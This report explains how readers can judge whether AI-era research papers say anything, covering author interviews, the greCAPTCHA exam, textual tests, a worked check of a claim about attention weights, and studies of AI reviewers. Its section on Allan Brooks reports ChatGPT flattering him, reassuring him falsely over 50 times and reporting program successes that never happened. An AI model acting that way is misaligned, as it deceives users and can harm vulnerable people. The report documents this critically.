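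One paper's authors withdrew it, another author was too busy to talk, and a third arranged a meeting but didn't turn up. Shah discussed the other seven papers with their authors, who included students, university teachers and independent researchers. Most had written their papers alone. He asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, and more detailed ones about particular formulas, theorems and experiments.

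| Result of the conversation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered everything | 1 |
| Explained the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

Each of the three papers in the last row had a single author. Two of these authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers. The third couldn't find where the paper gave or supported several key results claimed in its abstract. In its summary of the exercise, TMLR also said that most of the authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their work.

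Two authors who had failed basic questions in conversation later sent written answers. Detection software classed both authors' answers as entirely machine-written. If Shah had asked by email, he might have concluded that these authors understood their papers.

Ten papers are too few to show how common the problem is, and Shah chose them from papers already heading for rejection. He knew this when he met the authors, and he had no ordinary submissions for comparison. Some authors with good papers might struggle with a surprise question about notation, though presumably few would be unable to say what problem they were working on.

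Shah could judge the technical answers because he works in machine learning, and even he used an LLM to help him understand the papers. An outsider may learn more when an author does badly under questioning than when the author does well. They might not be able to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one, but they could notice that the author has no answer or can't find the part of the paper that is supposed to support the abstract.

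Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on the conversations for eight papers. 机器之心 also reports that TMLR's submissions tripled in a year, and single-author submissions rose to thirteen times their previous number. The journal now rejects about 53 per cent of submissions without review, up from about 6 per cent in 2023. Its editors are all volunteers and can't talk to everyone who submits.

### An exam on one's own paper

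Shah and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon have tried to automate the conversation. Their paper, *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026), describes a supervised exam that an LLM writes for each author. Authors upload a paper and say which parts they worked on. They then answer questions about those parts, and software grades the answers.

The prototype had four types of question, shown here with simplified examples.

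| Type | What the author has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Choose the version of a claim that matches the paper | Which of these four survey scales had a reliability of 0.82? |
| Unstated rationale | Justify a choice that the paper doesn't explain | Why did you always show some scenarios before others, and what problem could that cause? |
| Background knowledge | Explain a concept that the paper takes for granted | What does the Mann-Whitney test do, and why does it matter for your comparisons? |
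| Failure mode | Describe realistic conditions in which the method or finding would break down | When might learners stop preferring automatic hints to a teacher's help? |

The questions about failure are closest to this report's definition of content, because an author who can say when a finding would no longer hold has identified something that would be different if the finding were false.

Payan and colleagues tried the exam on 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, mostly doctoral students. Each answered eight questions on one of their own papers and eight on an unfamiliar paper, with 15 minutes for each set. They had received the unfamiliar paper the day before but did not know exactly what the test was for.

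People scored an average of 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. If you picked one test of each kind at random, the test on someone's own paper would have the higher score about 90 per cent of the time. This rises to 93 per cent without the planted-error questions. On those questions alone it is only about 60 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, because people could find the answers by searching the paper.

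One participant, who had asked an AI to explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand, scored 1.3 on that paper and 51 on their own paper. But another, who had prepared for only five minutes, scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper in a related area and 53.1 on their own. Evidently, experts can sometimes answer questions about work they had no part in.

Payan and colleagues found no reliable difference in exam scores between the 16 people whose unfamiliar paper was in their own field and the 15 whose paper was in another field. They take this as a sign that the exam measures more than general knowledge of a field. However, with groups this small, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. People also tended to score higher on background questions in their own field.

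The exam's error rate is a more serious problem. Payan and colleagues estimate that even at its best, it would wrongly flag about 20 per cent of real authors. They point out that expert reviewers disagree between a quarter and a third of the time about which of two papers is better. That comparison is not very reassuring, because an author suffers more from being falsely suspected of not understanding their own work than from an unlucky ranking.

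The harm these errors do depends on who takes the exam. Suppose it flags 20 per cent of authors who understand their papers and 90 per cent (an invented figure) of those who don't. If 100 of every 1,000 authors don't understand their papers, the exam flags 90 of them and 180 of the other 900, so two thirds of the flagged authors do understand their papers. If editors test only authors they already suspect, and half of those don't understand their papers, the exam flags 450 who don't and 100 who do out of every 1,000 tested. The share of flagged authors who understand their papers is then about 18 per cent.

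Real authors lost marks for several reasons. In interviews afterwards, 23 of the 31 participants said they had been unsure how much detail to give, and 16 disagreed with some of the grading, often because the software had rejected reasonable but unexpected answers. One protested, "I made this up myself," after losing marks for their account of something they had devised. Three got questions about parts of a paper that a co-author had handled. Many mentioned time pressure, as they had less than two minutes for each question. Some worried that the exam would disadvantage disabled people, slow readers and people who aren't native speakers of English.

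But some of the low scores seem deserved. One participant scored zero on background questions about their own paper and admitted to not fully understanding statistics that a mentor had helped with. Another said that researchers use certain statistical methods because they have to, without always understanding why. Authors had such gaps long before LLMs, so a low score doesn't show that a machine wrote the paper.

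The experiment also didn't include the people the exam is meant to catch. Someone who submits a machine-written paper to a journal that uses the exam could study the paper for weeks, whereas the participants had a day and little reason to try. Payan and colleagues hope that the exam will encourage authors to study their papers. If it does, passing would be weaker evidence that they did the research, but still good evidence that they understand the paper, which is what matters for deciding whether it has content.

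### New rules for 2027

From January 2027, some authors who submit to TMLR will have to take a greCAPTCHA interview before the journal sends their papers to reviewers. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) also announces that every author will have to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits into their wider research, and that the journal will expect more ambitious projects, since AI can now do much of the methodological work. Shah is both an editor-in-chief of TMLR and one of greCAPTCHA's designers, so an independent test of greCAPTCHA would be useful before other journals adopt it.

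As of August 2026, TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* require a paper to communicate its findings clearly to its intended human audience. A paper fails if readers can't work out the problem or the experimental setup, whether or not the writer used AI. The journal adds that a paper written by AI with little or no human involvement is unlikely to pass "with current AI systems".

The 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video instead of an interview. A listed author must appear on screen and explain the paper for 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides or edit the recording, but not to give the talk. Only the people judging the paper can see the video, and they don't have to watch it.

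STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee worried that authors of such papers wouldn't be able to answer basic questions at the conference. It also expected far more submissions than the 800 or so it had received in each of the previous two years. Despite a limit of five papers per author, STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions.

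A video is probably easier to fake than a conversation, because nobody can interrupt with a question. An author could learn a script written by an LLM, much as the actor who played Dr. Fox learned his lecture. Dr. Fox's audiences didn't specialise in game theory, but STOC's reviewers will know the subject. A specialist may well notice when a speaker spends time on the easy steps and hurries past the one that makes the proof work.

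Outsiders can't see these videos or take part in TMLR's interviews, but many researchers post recordings of their talks online. The questions at the end are likely to be more useful than the talk itself, because the speaker can't prepare for all of them and the people asking often know the field. A speaker who answers well might still be unable to do the research, just as Harry Collins could discuss gravitational waves fluently but couldn't do the physics. That would be a reason to doubt that the speaker did the research, but not to doubt that the paper says something.

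### Correct papers that nobody understands

The only author who answered all of Shah's questions had written a paper with a major error in one of its main conclusions. Shah found the error while reading the paper, and the author acknowledged it. The error is evidence that the paper had content. TMLR rejected the paper but will consider a corrected or more modest version.

Authors can also understand what they did without realising that it was a mistake. In another of the conversations, an author explaining an analysis unintentionally described p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until the results look statistically significant. Payan and colleagues state that an author who could check a paper may not have done so, and that a knowledgeable author can still invent data. The hoaxers who made up observations of dogs in Portland's parks could probably have answered any question about their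 paper.

An author's explanation doesn't show that a paper has content unless the explanation matches what the paper says. When asked about a text that is unclarifiable in Cohen's sense, an author may respond with a clear and sensible idea that isn't in the text. The interviewer has to compare the answers with the paper, which is difficult for an outsider.

A bad interview with an author is weaker evidence that a paper is empty than it might seem, and it will get weaker as LLMs get better at research. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of people who submit empty papers fail basic questions about them, compared with 5 per cent of people who submit papers with content. Failure is then 19 times as likely if the paper is empty. But if LLMs write so many good papers that half of the people who submit papers with content can't explain them, it is only 1.9 times as likely.

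In mathematics, a paper may be correct even if no human understands it. Someone could ask an LLM to prove a theorem, have a computer check every step in Lean, and submit the result without being able to explain any of it. That person would be like the blindfolded man repeating accurate descriptions of the traffic. The theorem would still make a definite claim, and other mathematicians could study the proof even if its official author never did.

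Journals and conferences may still have good reasons to reject such a paper, since they want authors who can take responsibility for their work and discuss it with others. STOC's *Call for Papers* describes the written paper as the main object of review, but the video instructions let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. An outsider who learns that STOC rejected a proof for this reason shouldn't conclude that the proof is wrong, let alone that it is empty.

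## Which tests can an outsider apply to the text itself?

Most readers will never get to question the author, but they can try things that should be possible if the text says something, such as putting its main claim in other words. Philosophers, teachers and bloggers recommend many such tests. Nobody seems to have measured how well outsiders can use them to tell empty papers from genuine ones, though some indirect evidence supports a few of them.

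### Other words and opposite words

A reader can try to restate the main claim without any of the text's special vocabulary. "The committee resolved to effect a downward adjustment of membership obligations" becomes "The committee cut the fees", which would be false if the fees had stayed the same. Swapping in synonyms or changing the word order isn't enough, because you can turn "The gostak distims the doshes" into "What the gostak does to the doshes is distim them" without understanding either sentence.

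A successful restatement shows that the claim has content. The main danger is that the reader has supplied the idea, as Dalton probably did with the sentence about wholeness, so each part of the restatement is worth checking against the words that are supposed to support it. A failed restatement shows much less, because an outsider would also be unable to restate many genuine papers.

Restating has more evidence behind it than most of the other tests. Summarising a text from memory makes readers better judges of how well they understand it. But Kara-Yakoubian's studies found no benefit from explaining when people judged scientific-sounding nonsense, which is the kind an outsider to a technical field has to worry about.

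Cohen suggests a different test, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. The reader adds "not" to a statement, or takes it out, and sees whether the statement becomes any more or less plausible. If it doesn't, Cohen thinks the statement is unclear. An obvious candidate is Heidegger's sentence "The nothing itself nothings," which Carnap used as a test case in his 1932 attack on metaphysics, according to The Point's *Calling Bullshit*. To most people, "The nothing itself does not nothing" will sound no more or less plausible.

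But plausibility depends on the reader. In 1976 Daniel Quillen and Andrei Suslin independently proved that every finitely generated projective module over a polynomial ring over a field is free. To someone who knows no algebra, the claim that some of these modules are not free sounds just as likely. A clear statement can also be as plausible as its negation, for example "The number of people in Leeds at this moment is even."

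Cohen's explanation of the test handles the Leeds case better than the test itself. He says people haven't understood a statement if they would react the same way to its negation, and anyone who had bet on an even number would certainly react differently. But this tests the reader's understanding, so an outsider who fails learns that they haven't understood the statement, which they probably knew. Cohen also offers the test only as a sufficient condition of unclarity, so a text that passes may still be unclarifiable.

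Outsiders can do more with a version of the test in which they negate one sentence and check whether the rest of the passage still fits, because it relies less on their sense of what is plausible. The GaugeZKP introduction, which *Is AI Writing Still Nonsense?* quotes, states that recent advances in cryptography "do not remove the model-level redundancy" in attention, a component of LLMs. If they did remove it, GaugeZKP would be unnecessary, so the sentence matters to the argument. A passage in which you could reverse any sentence without affecting how the others fit would be much more suspicious. But LLMs have become good at making sentences fit their neighbours, so passing this test is weaker evidence of content than it was in GPT-2's day. Cohen gives no data for his version, and this one is also only advice.

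### Consequences and cases

If a manufacturer claims that a new varnish protects boats better, you can ask what it is better than, after how many winters, and against what sort of damage. More generally, you can ask what anyone would observe if the claim were false. An outsider may not find an answer because, as Hempel's work on theoretical terms showed, a claim may have observable consequences only when combined with the rest of the theory.

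An outsider can also find an answer too easily. Suppose a consultancy says that its method aligns companies with their purpose, and points to a client's higher sales. Sales are observable, but they have no bearing on the claim if the consultancy would have said the same thing had they fallen.

A blog post called *AI makes skeptical reading more important* gives a checklist for judging expertise in an unfamiliar field. It recommends looking for predictions that could fail, trade-offs, and stated limits, such as "This holds for teams under roughly 50 engineers". The list is untested, and the post mentions that some of the ideas came from talking to LLMs, so LLMs can presumably produce text with these features too. GaugeZKP's introduction states two limits: the work of attention still grows with the square of the text's length, and the model's matrices must meet a specified condition. A reader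 who checked only for stated limits would rate it well.

A worked example is harder to fake. If a paper claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, you can try 10 and get 3 + 7. The example doesn't prove the general claim, but it shows that the claim has a definite meaning. Working through an example may also reveal that the claim is false or trivial. Some genuine results have no convenient example, however. John Nash proved that the first player can always win at the board game Hex, but his proof doesn't show how to win on a large board. An empty paper could also include a clear example unrelated to its grand claims. Mathematicians constantly try small cases, but that isn't evidence that outsiders can detect empty papers this way.

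### Definitions, references and familiar ground

Tracing one important term to its definition takes patience but not always expertise. "Gauge symmetry" is a good term to trace for GaugeZKP because it could be merely decorative. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) uses it to mean that two of attention's matrices affect training only through their product. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives equations for changing both matrices without changing their product, and a reader can check the arithmetic. A circular definition, such as "coherence is the degree to which a system coheres", is a bad sign.

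This test, too, is only advice, because a missing definition may be in a textbook or spread over many pages. Heidegger spends much of his lecture trying to explain what he means by "the nothing", so a reader who looks only for a one-line definition hasn't yet given him a fair hearing. A writer can also misuse a well-defined term, as Sokal did with a good deal of physics.

References are easier to check, and conferences have done so on a large scale. ICLR warned that careless use of LLMs often leads to invented references as well as false claims. Its automatic search for invented references in 2026 wrongly flagged many, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. ICLR therefore had at least three people check each flagged paper and let authors appeal. An outsider who can't find a reference should be just as careful before concluding that it doesn't exist.

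The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers* describes a submission on mapping brain activity whose references included made-up titles and co-authors called "Jane Doe". The authors corrected the list but withdrew the paper after reviewers found more errors. An invented reference is strong evidence that nobody checked the list, but weaker evidence that the paper has no content, since a careless author may still have made a claim about brains. A list without errors proves very little. Opening one of the cited papers to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it is more useful.

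Readers can also judge any part of a text that covers something they know. A nurse reading a machine learning paper about hospital alarms can tell whether it describes a ward correctly. A mistake there suggests carelessness, but experts often write badly about things at the edge of their field, and the method may still be sound. The novelist Michael Crichton complained that people spot the errors in a newspaper story about their own subject, then turn the page and trust the rest. He called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, but the evidence he gave was anecdotal.

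### GaugeZKP's claim about attention

Without its special vocabulary, GaugeZKP's introduction is roughly this: "Proving that an LLM computed its answer correctly takes a lot of work, and the work grows with the number of weights, the model's internal numbers. Some of these are redundant. So we rewrite the model to remove the redundancy, prove once that the new version matches the old one, and use the new version for every later proof." Each part corresponds to a sentence in the original.

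Checking the claim about redundancy requires a rough understanding of how attention works. An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Attention lets the model use information from some tokens when it processes others. It has several parts, called heads, that work in parallel. Each head multiplies one token's list by a matrix W_Q to get a "query", and another token's list by a matrix W_K to get a "key". It then multiplies the matching entries of the query and the key and adds up the results to get a score, which helps determine how much the first token draws on the second.

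A tiny head is enough for a worked case. Let each token have two numbers, and let each query and key be a single number. Suppose W_Q contains the weights 2 and 3, and W_K contains 4 and 1. For the tokens (1, 2) and (3, 1):

query = 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8

key = 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13

score = 8 × 13 = 104

If we now halve the weights in W_Q, to 1 and 1.5, and double those in W_K, to 8 and 2, the query becomes 4, the key becomes 26, and the score is still 104. The score would stay the same for any tokens. Unless the first weight in W_Q is zero, we can rescale the head to make that weight 1, which leaves three weights to record instead of four.

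In a real head, a matrix replaces the single number we used for rescaling. Write x and y for the two tokens' lists, as rows, and a raised T for the transpose of a matrix, which swaps its rows and columns. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the score is

(x W_Q)(y W_K)ᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

The weights affect it only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one that another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace W_Q by W_Q A, and W_K by W_K (A⁻¹)ᵀ. The new product is

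W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

so every score stays the same. Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, prove this for several heads at once, with a separate matrix for each. In experiments on GPT-2 models, *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* found that valid changes of this kind preserved the output to machine precision, while invalid ones caused large errors.

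So the claim has content, and it is true. If it were false, some choice of A would change a score. Checking it takes some matrix multiplication but no cryptography.

In a model with 768 numbers per token and 64 per query, about 4 per cent of the weights in W_Q and W_K are redundant. Each matrix has 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights, so together they have 98,304. We can freely choose the 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries of the matrix A to turn a block of W_Q into ones and zeros, so 4,096 of the 98,304 weights are redundant.

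That share is for one pair of matrices, and a model has many other weights. With 12 layers of 12 heads, the query and key matrices contain 589,824 redundant weights. Two other matrices in each head have the same kind of freedom, which brings the total to about 1.18 million. *Complete Characterization* likewise reports over 1.1 million in a model of 110 million weights, or about 1 per cent.

The introduction, as the essay quotes it, gives no figure for the saving, but it describes the work of a proof as roughly proportional to the number of weights. On that premise, removing 1 per cent of the weights would cut a 100-second proof to about 99 seconds. The method also needs a one-time proof that the two versions match. If that took as long as one ordinary proof, a company would have to prove about a hundred answers to make up the time.

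The redundant share is smaller in larger models. Van Nierop, who also counts some redundancy outside the attention heads, puts the total at 1.3 per cent for GPT-2, 0.7 per cent for its largest version and 0.3 per cent for a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights. The LLaMA figure is probably too high, because LLaMA rotates queries and keys to keep track of word order, and most choices of A would interfere with the rotation. According to *Complete Characterization*, the freedom in each query and key pair then typically shrinks to one complex number for every two dimensions of the head. A head of size 64 has 32 complex numbers of freedom, or 64 ordinary ones, which is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the weights in the pair.

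GaugeZKP may be referring to a larger redundancy. Karbevski and Mijoski also show that, under extra assumptions, a model can do without W_Q altogether, which removes a quarter of the attention weights. They trained a small model this way, and it matched the prediction error of a standard one despite having 8 per cent fewer weights (not counting those that represent the vocabulary). But they trained it from scratch, whereas GaugeZKP is supposed to rewrite an existing model without changing what it does. Their results on exact rewriting with several heads apply only to models without the normalisation steps that most LLMs use. They also say the freedom to choose A is far from enough to remove W_Q.

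Other researchers have greatly reduced the time or memory that proofs need by different means. *zkVC* (2025) reports proving matrix multiplication 12 times as fast by reorganising the calculation. *TeleSparse* (2025) reports cutting proof time by 46 per cent and memory by 67 per cent, while losing about 1 per cent in accuracy. It does so partly by "teleportation", which narrows the range of certain values inside a network by changing its weights without changing its function. So a symmetry can help a prover even if it removes hardly any weights. The calculation above counts against the route that GaugeZKP's introduction describes, but the full method might gain something in another way.

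A careful outsider can find two more problems in the introduction. It mentions QR, a standard procedure that can make the columns of a matrix perpendicular. QR picks one of the many equivalent versions, but by itself it doesn't turn any weights into ones or zeros, so the prover might have just as many multiplications to do.

The other problem is the promise of exact equivalence with "no approximation". The introduction also says that the method stores numbers at a scale of 2^16, as whole multiples of 1/65,536. At that scale, a third becomes 21,845/65,536, and three times that is 65,535/65,536, not 1. *Same Function, Different Gradients* specifies that rewriting attention is exact "in real arithmetic", which involves no rounding. There may be a way to handle the rounding, but an outsider can at least see a reason to ask about it.

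A random sentence from Pennycook and colleagues' experiments does much worse on the same tests.

| Test | GaugeZKP's claim about redundancy | "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" |
|---|---|---|
| Restate it | Some weights can change without affecting the output | Readers supply unrelated ideas |
| Negate it | The negation contradicts the arithmetic | "Wholeness disturbs infinite phenomena" sounds as good |
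| Ask what would differ | Some rewriting would change a score | No answer |
| Work a case | The score stays at 104 | No case to work |
| Trace a term | Other papers define the symmetry by an equation | No definition of "wholeness" |
| Check what you can | Matrix multiplication is enough | No references and no familiar part |

The failures alone don't prove that the sentence about wholeness is empty, because a reader who knows no algebra could fill in much the same column for the theorem about projective modules.

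### Adding up weak evidence

Usually no single test is decisive, and a reader has to combine several. The odds form of Bayes's rule makes this easy if we can estimate how often empty texts and texts with content fail each test. Imagine a reader who gets these results for a paper, with rates made up for the purpose:

| Result | Empty texts | Texts with content | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
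| Reader can't restate the claim | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Key definition goes round in a circle | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| The part the reader knows is garbled | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 1.5 × 4 × 2.5 = 15. If one paper in five from this source is empty, the odds that this one is empty rise from 1:4 to 15:4, a probability of about 79 per cent. If only one in a hundred is empty, the odds rise from 1:99 to 15:99, a probability of about 13 per cent.

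Multiplying the ratios works only if each new result adds information that the earlier ones didn't. Suppose the reader also can't say what would differ if the claim were false, and that this test, too, has failure rates of 90 per cent for empty texts and 60 per cent for texts with content. A reader who doesn't know what the words mean will fail both tests for that one reason. Of 100 empty texts, perhaps 90 defeat the first test and 88 of those also defeat the second. Of 100 texts with content, perhaps 60 defeat the first and 57 of those also defeat the second. The second failure then raises the ratio only from 1.5 to about 1.54 (88 to 57), whereas multiplying by another 1.5 would have given 2.25.

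The ratio for a second test should therefore measure how much likelier its result is for an empty text than for a meaningful one, counting only texts that gave the same result on the first test. Outsiders can seldom estimate this ratio, but they can ask what would make both tests fail. Restating, negating, looking for consequences and working a case can all fail because the reader lacks one piece of background, so four such failures should count for little more than one. Invented references and a garbled description of a hospital ward are a different kind of evidence, but they may also share a cause, such as an author pasting in an LLM's output without reading it.

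Passed tests count too, because a reader who keeps applying tests until one fails, and remembers only that one, can find a reason to dismiss any paper. One good restatement of a claim can outweigh many failures, as it does for GaugeZKP's claim about redundancy. But it shows only that the restated claim says something, and other parts of the paper may still be empty.

### When to stop

How sure a reader needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Treating a text as empty is the better bet when

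odds that it is empty > harm of a false dismissal ÷ harm of a false acceptance

Someone choosing what to read loses about as much by skipping a good paper as by wasting an hour on an empty one, so they can skip a paper that is more likely than not to be empty. Someone thinking of publicly accusing the author might judge a false accusation 50 times as bad as letting an empty paper pass, and would then need odds of 50 to 1, or about 98 per cent. The reader with odds of 15 to 4, or about 79 per cent, has enough reason to skip the paper but not to accuse its author.

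Between those two situations, it may be worth paying an expert. Suppose a company is considering a £40,000 tool that uses a paper's method. The tool will save it £70,000 if the paper has content and nothing if it is empty. (Plenty of papers with content describe methods that don't work, but leave that aside.) The company's own tests leave a 40 per cent chance that the paper is empty. Buying the tool now has an expected gain of

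0.6 × £30,000 − 0.4 × £40,000 = £2,000

The expert in the earlier example could follow 90 per cent of texts with content and wrongly saw sense in 10 per cent of empty ones. If the company buys the tool only when such an expert can follow the paper, the expected gain is

0.6 × 0.9 × £30,000 − 0.4 × 0.1 × £40,000 = £14,600

The expert's opinion is therefore worth up to £12,600. If the tool cost £400 and the savings shrank in proportion, the opinion would be worth at most £126, and the company might as well decide without the expert.

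It is often sensible to withhold judgement. A reader has no reason to keep testing a paper if none of their decisions depend on whether it is empty. The same is true if every remaining test requires the knowledge they lacked for the earlier ones and hiring an expert would cost more than the answer is worth.

Even inconclusive tests can save an expert time by narrowing the question. A cryptographer might need days to decide whether GaugeZKP is nonsense, but should need much less time to say whether rewriting the attention weights in this way could cut a prover's work by more than about 1 per cent.

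## Can software do the judging?

An outsider who doesn't have a cryptographer to consult can ask an LLM and get an answer within seconds. Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, relied on such answers for three weeks in May 2025, and they misled him badly. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times report, reconstructs the episode from his chat history.

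Brooks was 47, had never finished high school, and had no history of mental illness. He asked ChatGPT to explain pi, then tried out some ideas of his own, such as that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT called one of them revolutionary and helped him develop a theory it named "chronoarithmics". Over about 300 hours, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT produced more than a million. When ChatGPT told him that the theory had broken the encryption that protects global payments, he wrote to warn security agencies and experts, but only one person replied.

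Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. But if it would have done so whether or not the theory was sound, each answer had a likelihood ratio of 1, and even all of them together were no evidence for the theory. The computer programs that were supposed to prove the theory were no better as evidence. ChatGPT wrote real ones at first, but when they made little progress it reported successes that hadn't happened, and Brooks didn't know enough to notice. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the newspaper consulted, said the work was "blurring precise technical math terminology with more informal interpretations of the same words".

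*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks also consulted Google's Gemini, which first replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. This was not evidence that it did work, but it comforted him for a while. On 24 May he realised that he had been asking leading questions. He opened a new chat, described the discovery as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance of it being real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks spent the next half hour passing each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT replied that it had made the results up.

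Gemini probably did better the second time because of the fresh start and the neutral question, not because it was a better model. When the newspaper's reporters had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 continue the original conversation from various points, both went along with the theory much as ChatGPT had. Models have since differed more. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later test in which Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model held back.

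Gemini's correct answer also seems to have depended very little on the mathematics. Hardly anyone without training breaks modern encryption in three weeks, so a sensible person could have given the same answer without seeing a formula. Brooks needed to hear that answer, but the same reasoning would count against a genuine discovery by an unknown amateur.

### Asking a model that hasn't seen the work

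*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous eggsyntax, advises people in Brooks's position to open a chat with a leading model that has never discussed the work, with its memory of earlier chats turned off. It recommends attaching the work without saying whose it is, because models often praise a user's own ideas. It then suggests asking the model whether the work is valid and new, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether someone might have been fooled.

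People should decide how much weight to give the software's answer before they see it. If the answer is critical, they shouldn't take it back to the model that has been helping them, because that model will probably persuade them that the criticism is wrong. Even if the answer is favourable, they need to state a specific hypothesis, publish what it predicts, and run an experiment that could disprove it.

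In the discussion of *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, one commenter objected that it would be better to consider the model's arguments than to decide in advance how much weight to give them. eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled have already had plenty of feedback on the details, and find it easy to dismiss an answer they don't like. Deciding the weight in advance seems wiser for an outsider, who can't judge the arguments anyway. Another reader recognised their own project in the post's warning signs and felt crushed. They half-decided that the warning didn't apply and carried on, but pointed out that such advice could also put people off sensible ideas.

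Most of this advice also applies to reading someone else's paper. "Why is this paper important?" and "Why is this paper nonsense?" are both leading questions, and a model may answer either one fluently. To judge how far to trust an answer, a reader could try the same prompt on several papers known to be good and several known to be bad. Researchers have done this on a larger scale with AI reviewers, which are LLMs prompted to write peer reviews.

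### Are AI reviewers better than human ones?

Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about how good AI reviewers are. The more favourable one, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts well to help university researchers improve their drafts, and 88 per cent of the authors who answered a survey had rated their review's quality as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and once with a specially written prompt and web access.

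GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reviews without being told which were human. The AI reviews did better on every criterion and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. LLMs may prefer the style of other LLMs, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and asked former journal editors to judge a sample. Three editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 blind comparisons, according to 新智元's Chinese report *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026).

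In the less favourable study, *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) gave four LLMs 200 articles published that year in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (about 76 per cent), with rates that ranged from 17.5 per cent for one model to 100 per cent for another. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The worst model detected 17 per cent of these flaws and the best detected 60.5 per cent.

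A harsh verdict from the strictest model is uninformative, because that model gave one to every published article and can't give them to bad papers any more often. Harsh verdicts from the most lenient model could be useful. If it gave one to every bad paper, which is a generous assumption, a bad paper would be almost 6 times as likely to get a harsh verdict as a published article (100% against 17.5%). But a reader who has seen only one review can't tell whether a strict or a lenient model wrote it.

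Both studies could be right, because they judged reviews by different standards. The Harvard service asked its reviewers to suggest improvements to a draft and told them not to worry about whether it was good enough for a journal. A reviewer that finds something to improve in every paper does well by that standard. If it has to recommend a decision on a published article, the same habit can lead it to ask for major revisions, which Hamroun counts against it. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, takes King and Worthington's result as limited evidence that AI can help improve papers, but thinks an accountable editor should still decide what to publish.

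A review can also get a high rating for overall quality despite a serious omission. If a paper has nine small faults and one that ruins its conclusion, an AI review that explains seven of the small ones could easily be rated above a human review that mentions two of them and the ruinous one. The author might well learn more from the AI review, but someone deciding whether to believe the paper would need the human one. A study that planted the ruinous fault and scored reviews only on finding it would count the AI review as a complete failure.

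Hamroun's detection rates also look better when compared with human ones. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* ("Large Language Models Detected Methodological Errors in Clinical Studies Better Than People"), reports on a test of 15 models, which on average found between 53 and 99 per cent of the methodological errors in clinical papers. In an earlier experiment, 607 human reviewers found about 27 per cent. Because the models might have seen those papers in training, the researchers added trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. The errors in this test may have been easier to find than Hamroun's, which were specific to each field.

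The choice of measure can change the result even when the reviews are the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals was correct, significant and well supported. GPT-5.2 had a combined score of 60.0 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But when whole reviews were compared, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top human on only 48.6 per cent of papers, according to the project's page at Carnegie Mellon University. One possible reason is that the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms, while human reviews averaged almost nine.

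Kim and colleagues also explain why agreement with human verdicts is a poor test of an AI reviewer. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Each time, one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. A perfect reviewer would often disagree with verdicts this inconsistent.

### More models and more information

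Consulting several models can uncover more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through various LLMs and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The best system made 512 comments, and Litvak didn't check whether those that didn't match a planted error were correct, so we don't know how many false alarms a reader would have to sort through.

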